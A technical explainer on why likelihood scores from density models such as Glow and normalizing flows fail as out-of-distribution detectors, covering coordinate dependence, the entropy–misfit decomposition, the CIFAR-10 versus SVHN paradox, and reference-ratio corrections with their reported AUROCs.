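The choice of coordinates can make a detector reject normal inputs. If a ball of normal inputs contains 5 per cent of the probability, we can choose s to be 0.1 inside the ball and 1 outside, with a smooth transition. A detector that flags the lowest 5 per cent of densities then flags the ball and accepts everything else, including all the real anomalies. A detector that flags log-densities far from the average does the same, because the average is close to the value outside the ball.

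A natural defence is to insist on coordinates in which the data follow a standard distribution, such as the Gaussian noise of a flow. The second proposition rules this out. In two or more dimensions, for any two points inside the space, there is a continuous invertible map that exchanges their densities and leaves the overall distribution exactly as it was. The construction has three main steps:

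1. Map the distribution to a uniform one, using the CDFs.
2. Rotate the space around the midpoint between the two points. The rotation is 180 degrees at their distance from the midpoint, so they trade places, and it fades to zero further out. Rotation preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform.
3. Undo the first step, which restores the original distribution.

If the points lie too close to the edge for a rotation, a linear map first makes room for it. In a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density at the centre is about 3,000 times the density four standard deviations away. After the swap, the input that was at the centre has the low density and the outlying input has the high one, but a plot of the whole data set would look the same. Knowing the exact density, and that it is Gaussian, is therefore not enough to determine which inputs are anomalies.

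These are existence proofs, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely design input features to defeat a detector. Their last example, which needs no contrived map, is an image of 15,625 pixels, each a random point in RGB space.

| Colour | Range of each colour value | Share of pixels | Volume of the region | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 to 10 | 99.89% | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| White | 255 to 256 | 0.10% | 1 | 0.001 |
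| Dark grey | 10 to 11 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.0001 |

A person looking at the image would pick out the 16 or so white pixels on a black background. The detector accepts both black and white because black is spread over a thousand times the volume of white, which gives them the same density. It flags only the one or two dark grey pixels, which look almost the same as black.

### Tests with ordinary changes of variable

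Kasieczka and colleagues first tested trained detectors on artificial data. Background events came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the signal the detector should find came from N(1,1). In these coordinates, the background density is low in both tails, and the right-hand tail contains many signal events.

Applying the CDF of the background makes its density uniform, which leaves no low-density tail to search. The function tanh(x + 2) is worse for detection, because it squeezes large values of x together just below 1. The background density is originally 0.24 at x = 1, the centre of the signal, and 0.40 at x = 0. After the transformation, the density is 24.5 at the centre of the signal and 5.6 at the point that was x = 0, so the signal is now in a region of high background density.

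The experiment used a two-dimensional version of these data and three detectors. The first was a normalizing flow that scored events by their density. The second was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, and it used the reconstruction error as a rough stand-in for low density. Both worked reasonably well in the original coordinates, failed to find the signal after the CDF transformation, and did worse than chance after the tanh transformation. The third was a weakly supervised classifier, trained to distinguish pure background from a mixture that also contained signal events. It performed the same in all three coordinate systems.

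The transformations in this test were deliberately extreme, so Kasieczka and colleagues repeated it on simulated proton collisions from the LHC Olympics, a community challenge in anomaly detection. The signal is a pair of new particles with masses of 500 and 100 GeV. Each decays into a jet, a narrow spray of particles, and the masses m₁ and m₂ of the two jets help identify them. Jet masses cover a wide range, so physicists often take their logarithms first, which multiplies the density by m₁m₂. This factor is 20 times larger for an event with jet masses of 500 and 100 GeV than for an event with two jets of 50 GeV.

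A flow estimated the density of the background events in both versions, and the researchers selected the 1 per cent of events with the lowest density from each. The two selections shared only about 20 per cent of their events. The coordinates also affected how well the flow found the signal, and they affected the autoencoder more, though performance varied less than in the artificial test. The weakly supervised classifier again did equally well in both versions.

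Amram and colleagues, in a review four years later, call this dependence an inherent limitation of all outlier detection. They prefer weak supervision for finding a group of similar anomalies, but that method needs a sample that already contains some of them. They still recommend outlier detection for screening events in real time. An OOD detector that receives one image at a time likewise has no such sample to use.

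### "Pixel values are fixed by convention"

Almost everyone gives detectors images as red, green and blue values, not as the tanh of those values. This convention makes the ranking by likelihood well defined, but it was adopted for displaying and storing pictures and has no particular connection with which pictures are anomalous.

Le Lan and Dinh point out that a pixel value depends on many choices. Manufacturers tuned film and sensors to reproduce the "Shirley card", a reference portrait for calibrating colour. Some cameras combine several exposures to cover a wider range of brightness, and the makers of data sets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN shrank the images. Different choices would have given the same scenes different densities.

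Even switching to another common colour system can change the log-density a lot. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) converted the first 20 CIFAR-10 test images from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value, which is widely used in image editing. The log-density fell by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per colour value, depending on the image. Because the falls differ between images, the conversion could change which images a detector flags. The largest difference, 1.58 bits, exceeds the 1.075 bits between the CIFAR-10 and SVHN averages. Dauncey and colleagues did not convert SVHN images in this test, so it does not show whether the new colour system would make the SVHN failure better or worse.

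Symmetry sometimes provides a better reason than convention for choosing particular coordinates. Whitten, Cicero and Hong (2026), in *Equiprobability Anomaly Detector Using Angular Distributions*, mainly use the angles at which particles emerge to describe collisions that produce top quarks. Rotating the whole event does not change volumes in these coordinates, so the symmetry of the physics provides a natural way to measure density. Before simulating the detector's imperfections, they got AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.67 for two kinds of signal, about the same as a normalizing flow on the same angles. Classifiers trained on labelled signals reached 0.89 and 0.92. Well-justified coordinates make the density less arbitrary, but the events someone wants to find may still not have low density. Photographs have no comparable symmetry that would justify using red, green and blue values as coordinates.

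### "Digital images are discrete"

A stronger objection is that the formula applies only to densities. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN gives each image a probability, and relabelling the possible images doesn't change their probabilities. Flows are similar in practice. With the uniform noise that Theis and colleagues recommend, a flow's density on the 0–256 scale approximates the probability of an 8-bit file, and that probability doesn't seem arbitrary.

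The objection is right about the formula, but the choice of cubes is also arbitrary, because someone had to decide how to divide a continuous range of light into 256 levels. Equal steps of intensity give the darkest tenth of the range about 26 levels, while equal steps of the square root of intensity give it about 81. The square-root scale therefore spreads the same total probability of dark images over roughly three times as many possible values per pixel, so each dark image tends to become less probable. Le Lan and Dinh make the same point about text, where the probability of a passage depends on how the system splits it into tokens, whether it merges different forms of a word, and which language it uses.

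Whether a result looks suspicious can depend on how outcomes are grouped. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, considers a coin that comes up heads very slightly more than half the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, even though that result would look like a fault. If we record only the number of heads, 100 heads has a probability of around 10⁻³⁰, against about 0.08 for 50 heads, and the fault becomes obvious. But Theis warns against trying groupings until one gives a low probability. Any sequence, such as strict alternation of heads and tails, is extremely improbable if it is the only one in its group, so a tester who tried every grouping would reject every sequence. Choosing a sensible grouping requires some prior idea of what a fault would look like.

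### Why a ratio of two densities does not change

If p and q are two densities for the same data, changing coordinates divides both by the same stretch factor, which cancels:

p_Y(y) / q_Y(y) = p_X(x) / q_X(x)

The ten lifetimes with a mean of 2 have a log-likelihood 0.72 higher at τ = 2 than at τ = 3, whether one records times, square roots or squares. The extra term from the change of coordinates does not contain τ, so it adds the same amount to the log-likelihood of every candidate value, which is also why Heinrich's substitution left τ̂ unchanged. The term cancels in the KL divergence too, because the divergence is an average log-ratio. Dauncey and colleagues prove that the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to a network's weights is also unaffected, and they base a detector on this gradient. They suggest that this invariance may explain how maximum likelihood can train good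 image generators even though the likelihood value is a poor detector.

The weakly supervised classifier was stable because it learns a ratio. It outputs the probability h that an event came from the mixture rather than the pure background, and the odds h/(1 − h) are approximately proportional to the mixture density divided by the background density.

A ratio score needs a second distribution, and choosing one requires a guess about the anomalies. The raw likelihood also contains such a guess. Heinrich describes it as a ratio whose denominator is uniform in whichever variables the physicist chose. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that the likelihood is the optimal detector if OOD inputs are uniformly distributed. Images drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values look like television static, not house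 numbers. A distribution that is uniform in red, green and blue is also not uniform in hue, saturation and value.

Cancellation also requires the two densities to describe the same two distributions before and after the change of coordinates. Dauncey and colleagues note that some methods build the second distribution by replacing random pixels with uniformly distributed values. Doing this in another colour system would produce a different distribution, so the result would again depend on the coordinates.

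### Why a better model does not help

The stretch factor depends only on the input and the change of coordinates, not on the model's parameters, so the shifts that Dauncey and colleagues calculated apply to any density over images, including the true one. A larger network, more training data or frozen weights would not reduce them. In high dimensions, small shifts at each pixel can add up to thousands of bits. A density is the same in all coordinates only if it is zero, so the argument would fail if foreign images lay wholly outside the support of the training data.

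Heinrich's objection therefore applies fully to neural density models, but it does not explain why SVHN images score higher than CIFAR-10 images when the coordinates are pixel values. Other coordinates could reverse that ranking. Changing the coordinates would shift an image's score by the same amount under a model trained on CIFAR-10 as under one trained on SVHN, so only the difference between the two models' scores for that image would stay the same.

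## How the likelihood mixes misfit with entropy, and what a reference likelihood corrects

Even with the pixel coordinates fixed and the model frozen, SVHN images score higher than CIFAR-10 images. A short identity shows how this could happen even under a perfect model. Let q be the distribution that produced the data and p the model. For any input x,

−log p(x) = −log q(x) + log [q(x)/p(x)]

Averaging over inputs from q gives

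E_q[−log p(x)] = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The entropy H(q) measures how varied the data are and does not depend on the model. The KL divergence measures how badly the model fits the data. A low average likelihood can therefore come from a bad fit or from varied data, and the value alone doesn't show which.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, apply the identity to a model p_θ trained on data from P and tested on foreign data from Q. The foreign data have the higher average likelihood exactly when

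H(Q) + KL(Q‖p_θ) < H(P) + KL(P‖p_θ)

If the model is perfect, the last term is zero. Foreign data still score higher than the training data if their entropy is lower by more than their divergence from the model.

### A Gaussian example

Suppose the training data come from a standard Gaussian, N(0, I), in 3,072 dimensions, and the model has learned this distribution exactly. The foreign data come from N(0, 0.25·I), which has the same mean and half the standard deviation. A Gaussian with variance s in every coordinate has a KL divergence from the model of ½(s − 1 − ln s) nats per coordinate, and its entropy differs from the model's by ½ ln s. For s = 0.25 these are 0.318 and −0.693. Over all 3,072 coordinates, the totals in nats are:

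| | Training data | Foreign data |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 4,359 | 2,230 |
| KL divergence from the model | 0 | 977 |
| Average negative log-likelihood | 4,359 | 3,207 |

A typical foreign input has a density about e⁹⁷⁷ times higher under its own distribution than under the model, so a test that used both distributions would almost never confuse foreign inputs with training inputs. But the foreign data's entropy is 2,129 nats lower than the training data's. This outweighs the 977 nats of misfit, so the model gives foreign inputs a log-likelihood 1,152 nats higher on average than training inputs. Foreign inputs lie about 28 units from the centre and training inputs about 55. The model's density is higher nearer the centre, even though the training data almost never fall there.

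Individual scores could still overlap a lot even if their averages differ. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem bound this overlap using Chebyshev's inequality. If a foreign score minus a normal one has mean μ > 0 and variance σ², the foreign input scores higher in at least a fraction 1 − σ²/μ² of pairs. Here μ is 1,152 and σ is about 40, so the foreign input scores higher in at least 99.8 per cent of pairs, and the AUROC is practically zero.

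Swapping the two distributions removes the problem. If the model has learned N(0, 0.25·I), data from N(0, I) score 4,608 nats lower than the training data, because they fit the model badly and have higher entropy. The entropy explanation therefore predicts the asymmetry between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, provided that SVHN has the lower entropy.

### Ranking models and certifying one

Researchers often rank generative models by their bits per dimension on held-out data, and the identity justifies this. The entropy term is the same for every model tested on the same data, so any difference in average log-likelihood comes from a difference in KL divergence. Nalisnick and colleagues used a small version of Glow that reached 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, against 3.35 for the original. The small model's KL divergence is therefore larger by 0.11 bits per colour value, or about 340 bits per image.

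The figure of 3.46 bits per dimension doesn't show on its own how well the model fits. It could consist of 3.46 bits of entropy and no misfit, or of 2 bits of entropy and 1.46 bits of misfit, in which case the misfit would total about 4,500 bits per image. Telling these apart requires the entropy of the photographs, which nobody knows. A better model's figure gives an upper limit on that entropy, because a KL divergence can't be negative. A flow-matching model has since reached 2.85 bits per dimension. If the two figures are comparable, the small Glow model has a misfit of at least 0.61 bits per dimension, or nearly 1,900 bits per image. This comparison can't show that the newer model is close to the true distribution, because a still better model may follow.

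The ranking also applies only to P, the distribution the test data come from. KL(P‖p_θ) is an average over images from P, so the model that ranks first on CIFAR-10 may not be the best at detecting that images of house numbers are out-of-distribution.

### Low entropy and high likelihood in images

The same kind of limit helps separate misfit from entropy in the SVHN scores. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained a Glow model on SVHN. It averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, so their entropy is at most 2.057 bits per dimension. The CIFAR-10 model averaged 2.389 on the same images, so its KL divergence on SVHN is at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model fits SVHN badly, but SVHN has so little entropy that the total is still well below the 3.464 bits per dimension the model averages on CIFAR-10. Handwritten digits show the same pattern.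 A model trained on digits averages 1.262 bits per dimension on them and the clothing model averages 1.833, so the clothing model's misfit is at least about 450 bits per image. Its average on digits is still well below the 2.958 it averages on clothing.

To explain the gap, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-density near the average image x₀ by a quadratic. If both data sets have that average, then

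E_Q[log p] − E_P[log p] ≈ ½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_Q − Σ_P)]

where ∇² log p is the curvature of the log-density and Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariances of the two data sets. The log-density typically curves downwards from x₀, so data that spread less around x₀ lose less. In the Gaussian example the curvature is −1 in every direction and the formula is exact, giving ½ × 0.75 × 3,072 = 1,152.

They applied the formula to a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. This mattered because the volume term had seemed to cause the failure in ordinary Glow, where SVHN images scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 images on the density of the latent noise but much higher on volume. Summed over all pixel positions, with colours scaled from 0 to 1, the variances of the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. All three are smaller for SVHN,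 so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever weights the model learns, and the constant-volume model did give SVHN the higher likelihood. Moving every colour value towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, also raised the likelihood of both data sets.

Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude. For the constant-volume model it uses only the variances, so it can't distinguish a photograph from television static with the same variances. Compressed file size is a better measure of complexity, because compression also exploits patterns such as flat areas and repeated edges. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measured each image's complexity this way and concluded that complexity influences likelihood too much. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and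 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes one of their experiments, which started from random noise and repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels, then enlarged the result to the original size. The simpler images tended to get higher likelihoods. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports that rectified flows, a newer type of model based on flow matching, show the same bias on held-out images.

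These results are correlations or involve artificial images. Kim and Yoon instead raised the entropy of real foreign images. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 or CelebA and added Gaussian noise to the SVHN test images only. The AUROC of the likelihood score rose steadily with the noise and was close to 1 once its standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, on a scale where colours run from 0 to 1. For noise with standard deviation σ in d dimensions, they prove that the average log-likelihood of the normal images exceeds that of the noisy foreign images by at least

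(d/2) ln(e^(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P‖p_θ)

The bound leaves out the divergence of the noisy images from the model, which may also grow, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of entropy. But entropy alone can account for much of the result. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.6 of the 256 colour levels, has an entropy of 3.4 bits per colour value. An image with independent noise added has at least as much entropy as the noise. No density model could therefore average less than 3.4 bits per dimension on noisy SVHN images, even if it were trained on them. That is almost as high as the average for Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model on CIFAR-10.

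A poor fit to the training images can't be the whole explanation either. A model fits its own samples perfectly, so their average negative log-likelihood is exactly the model's entropy. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) compared such samples with images from other datasets. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against SVHN was 0.063 with real CIFAR-10 images and 0.014 with the model's own samples, so SVHN images had the higher likelihood even more often when compared with the samples.

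The same comparison also revealed misfit that the ordinary test had missed. A flow trained on handwritten digits separated real digits from clothing perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but it gave clothing images a higher likelihood than digits it had generated itself in 99 per cent of pairs. The flow's entropy must therefore be far above its average loss on real digits. Cao and colleagues found the same kind of gap in language models.

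Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge a limit to their explanation. If a perfect model of CIFAR-10 gave zero density to the house numbers in SVHN, the KL divergence would be infinite, and no difference in entropy could offset it. Actual models give SVHN images finite scores, which suggests that model error also contributes. The identity shows how low entropy can outweigh a finite divergence, but not why the divergence is so small.

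### Intrinsic dimension as a local measure

Entropy is defined for a distribution, so it cannot be computed for the single image a detector is given. Kamkari and colleagues instead use the local intrinsic dimension, which is defined at each point. It is the number of independent directions in which one can move from the point while staying on the surface where the data lie. A point on a circle has a local intrinsic dimension of 1, even if the circle lies in a two-dimensional plane.

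Their illustration is a three-dimensional model made of two Gaussians. The main one has standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller standard deviation ε in the third. The other has a tiny weight δ, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The density at the centre of this small component is higher than at the centre of the main one whenever ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, it is about ten times higher. The model would still generate a point from the small component only once in a hundred samples, because the high-density region has a very small volume. Each direction that shrinks from σ to ε also lowers the entropy, here by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, so low intrinsic dimension is closely related to low entropy.

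For a normalizing flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension from the matrix of derivatives of the map from noise to image. They count its singular values above a threshold, because a tiny singular value means the map almost flattens the corresponding direction. They set the threshold so that the average estimate for training images matches a separate estimate from neighbouring training images. The detector flags an input if either its likelihood or its intrinsic dimension is low.

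With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the second criterion raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.063 to 0.936. For clothing against digits, it rose from 0.073 to 0.951, and for SVHN against CIFAR-10, where the likelihood already worked, it stayed at 0.987. Diffusion models gave similar results. Intrinsic dimension alone scored 0.936 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN but 0.014 when the datasets were swapped, because it detects only images that are simpler than the training data.

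The method was much weaker on harder pairs, with an AUROC of 0.655 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA and 0.562 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. It also depends on how one counts singular values. With a fixed threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 0.936 to 0.730. These AUROCs are also somewhat optimistic because, for each false-alarm rate, they are based on the pair of likelihood and dimension thresholds that catches the most foreign inputs. An operator without foreign examples couldn't find that pair.

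### Subtracting the entropy from binned data

For binned data, statisticians solved the entropy problem by subtracting the entropy. Suppose n observations fall into N bins, with nᵢ in bin i. Let p̂ᵢ = nᵢ/n be the observed share and pᵢ the model's probability. The identity holds with the observed shares in place of q:

−(1/n) ln L = H(p̂) + KL(p̂‖p)

The saturated model gives each bin its observed share. Its KL divergence is zero, so its negative log-likelihood per observation is just H(p̂). Subtracting this and multiplying by 2n leaves only the misfit:

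−2 ln(L/L_sat) = 2 Σ nᵢ ln(nᵢ/(n pᵢ)) = 2n KL(p̂‖p)

Baker and Cousins (1984) recommended this kind of statistic for fitting curves to histograms in physics, in *Clarification of the use of CHI-square and likelihood functions*. Minimising it gives the same parameter estimates as maximum likelihood, because L_sat doesn't depend on the parameters. In large samples the minimum follows a chi-square distribution if the model is right, so it can also be used to test the fit.

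The die whose faces came up 3, 9, 11, 8, 10 and 19 times has a negative log-likelihood of 107.5 under the fair-die model and 100.6 under the saturated model. The test statistic is twice the difference, 13.8, which is close to Pearson's 13.6 and gives a p-value of 0.017. For 60 sixes, the fair-die value is still 107.5, but the saturated model assigns every roll probability one, so its value is zero. The statistic is then 215, which no fair die would plausibly produce. A machine that repeatedly prints one to six in order still has a statistic of zero, as it did with Pearson's test.

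Cowan and Lista note that this statistic approaches its chi-square distribution faster than Pearson's does, so its p-values are generally more accurate. Baker and Cousins warn of possible bias when there are few events.

### Why unbinned data have no ready reference

The correction disappears as the bins get narrower. Once every occupied bin contains a single observation, every observed share is 1/n, and the saturated likelihood is (1/n)ⁿ for every data set of size n. Subtracting its logarithm then shifts all their log-likelihoods equally, so the defects of the raw likelihood remain. The deviance of a logistic regression on single outcomes fails for a similar reason. The problem is worse with a density, because the most flexible model places an infinitely high spike on each observation.

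Raja's *A General Theory of Goodness of Fit in Likelihood Fits* proposes a smoother reference, a density estimated by placing a small bump, or kernel, on each observation and averaging the bumps. The test statistic is the log-likelihood under this estimate minus the log-likelihood under the fitted model. For binned data, the same reasoning gives Baker and Cousins's formula.

He tested the method on 1,000 simulated decay times from an exponential distribution, restricted to values between 1 and 5, with extra events clustered around 2. With 85 extra events, the statistic was 3.0 standard deviations above its average for a correct model, while a binned chi-square test showed no significant misfit (42 with 39 degrees of freedom). With 50 extra events, neither test detected them.

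The result depends on the width of the kernels. With one width for all the data, the statistic averaged 9.1 for correct models, with a spread of 2.6. With widths that adapted to the local density, it averaged 2.8, with a spread of 1.8. Kernels near zero also extended into negative decay times, so Raja used the fitted model's cumulative distribution to make the data uniform and then joined the two ends of the interval. Raja had no theoretical distribution for the unbinned statistic, so p-values require simulation.

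This approach does not extend to single images, because the density estimated from one observation is a single kernel evaluated at its own centre, which gives the same value for every input. More images would not help much. The rule Raja quotes makes the kernel width proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)), where n is the number of observations and d is the number of dimensions. Going from one observation to 50,000 narrows the kernel by 88 per cent in one dimension, but by only 0.35 per cent in 3,072 dimensions.

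### Reference models for a single image

An OOD detector therefore has to get its reference from somewhere other than the density of the data being tested. Several detectors use a score of the form

S(x) = log p_θ(x) − log r(x)

where r is a second density or probability, and a low score means that x is probably foreign. A change of coordinates cancels in this ratio, and on average so does the entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that for inputs from Q the average score is

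KL(Q‖r) − KL(Q‖p_θ)

Treating r as a substitute for the saturated model is an interpretation. Serrà and colleagues, for example, compare their score to Bayesian model comparison. The two also differ because the saturated model is fitted to the data under test. Its likelihood is therefore never lower than the tested model's, and the difference has a known distribution in large samples. Most OOD references are chosen in advance, so the score can have either sign and the threshold has to come from held-out images.

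A detector works only if its reference fits the foreign data well compared with how it fits the training data, so cancelling the entropy is also not enough on its own. In the Gaussian example, suppose the reference is N(0, 4·I), which is wider than the training distribution. Training inputs then score 977 nats on average and foreign inputs 1,841, so the ranking is still reversed. If the reference is the foreign distribution N(0, 0.25·I) itself, training inputs average 2,479 and foreign inputs −977, and the detector works.

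Ren and colleagues (2019) train a second, background model with the same architecture on training images whose pixels have been randomly changed. The changes are meant to destroy the objects but keep the background statistics, so that subtracting the second model's log-likelihood from the first's leaves the evidence about the objects. The method needs no outside images, but its users have to tune the amount of perturbation and, according to Kamkari and colleagues, the weight on the second term. Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020) instead train the reference on 80 million varied small images. This reference models images in general, but it requires a large outside collection that covers the kinds of foreign images that might turn up.

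**Compressors.** Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary image compressor as the reference. If the compressed file has L(x) bits, the compressor in effect gives the image a probability of 2^(−L(x)), so the score is

S(x) = log₂ p_θ(x) + L(x)

The model gives an image of a house number a high likelihood, but the image also compresses to a small file, and the two largely offset each other. Kamkari and colleagues describe the full version, which tries several formats such as PNG and JPEG2000 and uses the smallest file. This reference most resembles a saturated model, because a good general-purpose compressor adapts to whatever image it gets. If the compressor used only H(Q) bits on average for every source Q, the average score would be exactly −KL(Q‖p_θ). Real compressors use more, and the extra bits raise the score, so a foreign image that compresses inefficiently can look normal.

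Serrà and colleagues report that their score matches or outperforms existing methods on a wide range of data sets and models. Two later comparisons are less favourable. Kamkari and colleagues tested the complexity score and Ren and colleagues' ratio on a spline flow. Kim and Yoon tested a complexity score and a likelihood ratio on ResFlow, a flow built from residual networks. The table gives the AUROCs.

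| Trained on | OOD inputs | Flow | Likelihood | Complexity score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Spline | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ResFlow | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.851 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Spline | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ResFlow | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.964 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | Spline | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.666 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | ResFlow | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.972 |
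| MNIST | FashionMNIST | Spline | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | ResFlow | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.087 |
| CelebA | SVHN | ResFlow | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.446 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | ResFlow | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.183 |

The complexity score corrects much of the likelihood's failure on SVHN, but it often worsens detection where the likelihood already worked. The worst case is the ResFlow model trained on digits, where it lowers the AUROC against clothing from 0.979 to 0.341. On the CelebA model, it improves detection of SVHN but leaves detection of CIFAR-10 close to chance, at 0.574. The spline flow trained on CIFAR-10 is also near chance on CelebA faces, at 0.479. When Kamkari and colleagues varied the weight on the correction, weights that improved detection of simple out-of-distribution images worsened it for complex ones, so an operator would need to know in advance which kind to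 expect. They suspect that earlier papers missed this because those papers left out the dataset pairs on which the raw likelihood does well.

The two studies' results differ sharply on some pairs, even for the raw likelihood of digits under a clothing model. The studies used different flows and prepared the images differently. Kim and Yoon, for instance, enlarged the greyscale images and copied them into three colour channels. So neither set of results reliably predicts how a score will do on another model.

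**Refitting to the input.** Xiao and colleagues (2020) developed likelihood regret for VAEs, on which the other ratios work less well. The detector keeps the VAE's decoder fixed, re-optimises the distribution of codes q(z|x) for the input x alone, and measures how far the lower bound on the log-likelihood rises:

R(x) = (bound with codes refitted to x) − (bound with the encoder's codes)

Regret is the rise in the encoder's bound on log p_θ(x) when the encoder is refitted to the input x, and a large rise marks the input as foreign. This is the only one of these references fitted to the input under test, as a saturated model would be. But the decoder can't change, so the refitted model is far from saturated. The gap between the encoder's original bound and the true log p_θ(x) is the KL divergence from q(z|x) to the correct distribution of codes for x, and regret can't be larger than this gap.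 Regret therefore measures how badly the encoder handles the input. That may be a good sign that the input is foreign, but it doesn't measure the misfit between the input's source and the model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe the method as successful. It requires a separate optimisation for every input and applies only to models with an encoder of this kind.

### Adding entropy instead of subtracting it

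Kim and Yoon's noise experiment suggests another approach, which is to leave the score alone and raise the entropy of foreign inputs. A detector can't add noise only to foreign images, because it doesn't know which they are. Their method, called SPEM, uses a ResNet-152 image classifier, already trained on ImageNet, to convert every training image into a list of features. It then finds the highest cosine similarity λ between the features of the new input and those of any training image, and adds noise:

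x′ = x + ε, where ε ~ N(0, ((1 − λ)α)² I)

The score is the flow's log-likelihood of x′. With α = 0.4, as in the main experiments, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.04 for an image with a similarity of 0.9, and 0.16 for an image with a similarity of 0.6.

SPEM raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.992 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.582 to nearly 1.000 for CelebA against CIFAR-10, where the complexity score had failed. Its lowest AUROC on ten pairs was 0.921, for clothing against digits. But the similarity λ without any flow did at least as well on nine of the ten pairs, and Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM is better than λ. These results therefore come mainly from the classifier's features.

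A variant that discards the image and gives the flow only the noise did about as well as SPEM, scoring 0.994 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The noise has this much effect because quadrupling its standard deviation, from 0.04 to 0.16, adds 2 bits of entropy per colour value, or 6,144 bits per image. That is nearly twice the average likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiment, so the noise can easily outweigh whatever the flow has learned about the picture. Kim and Yoon conclude that a flow's likelihood depends more on entropy than on what an image shows.

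They also tested whether the flow contributes anything when the similarity is less informative. They replaced λ with random numbers that were slightly higher for normal images. These numbers alone gave an AUROC of about 0.76. With a flow trained on SVHN, SPEM then reached between 0.78 and 0.82 on three foreign data sets, so the flow added information. However, the same flow's raw likelihood, with no added noise, had reached at least 0.995 on all three.

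## What a test on one likelihood number cannot detect

Even the raw likelihood is a ratio, with a uniform distribution as its denominator, and Heinrich uses this to recast the physicists' check as a choice between two hypotheses. H₀ is that the data came from the model. H₁ is that they came from a flat distribution, which has the same density throughout the region containing the data. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

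λ(x) = L(x | H₀) / L(x | H₁) = L(x) / constant

Ranking data by likelihood is therefore the same as ranking them by how strongly they favour the model over the flat distribution. Both distributions are fully specified, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on the likelihood gives the most powerful test of its size for telling the model's data from flat data. But this test cannot detect that data fit neither distribution.

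*Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) applies a density threshold to a network that monitors oil flow in pipelines. The threshold is based on the same assumption, that novel inputs are spread evenly over the input space.

For images, the flat alternative is television static, which takes 8 bits per colour value to encode. By the 2018 Glow scores, the model encodes an average CIFAR-10 image in about 13,900 fewer bits than the static alternative does, and an average SVHN image in about 17,200 fewer. A test of photographs against static therefore easily accepts SVHN's house numbers, because they resemble static even less than the photographs do. The test does detect real static. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for the likelihood on uniform noise, with Glow models trained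 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN.

### An impostor that passes more often than the real data

Heinrich gives an example with no fitted parameters, so the circularity of the exponential fit plays no part in it. The model is the exponential density e^(−t), with a mean lifetime fixed at 1. For N decay times with average t̄,

−ln L = N t̄

For exponential data, this statistic has a mean and variance of N. If the data instead come from a triangular density, 1 − |t − 1| for t between 0 and 2, the mean is still N because these times also average 1, but the variance is only N/6.

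With N = 100, both kinds of data give an average −ln L of 100, with a standard deviation of 10 for exponential data and 4.1 for triangular data. A test that rejects the 5 per cent of exponential data sets with the lowest likelihood rejects any data set with −ln L above about 117. Fewer than one triangular data set in 50,000 exceeds that threshold, so triangular data pass the test more often than data from the exponential model itself. Statisticians call this defect test bias, and Heinrich calls a distribution that passes because of it an impostor.

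Other tests would easily distinguish the two distributions. About 13.5 per cent of exponential times exceed 2 and no triangular time does, so the chance of 100 exponential times all being below 2 is about one in two million. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 0.27, twice the 0.136 at which a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with 100 observations rejects. A test on the likelihood does not detect the difference because both kinds of data lie equally far from the flat distribution on average, and the triangular data fluctuate less around that average.

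Rejecting suspiciously high likelihoods as well doesn't help. If the physicist accepts only values of −ln L between 80 and 120, the test passes about 95 per cent of exponential data sets and rejects only about one in a million triangular ones.

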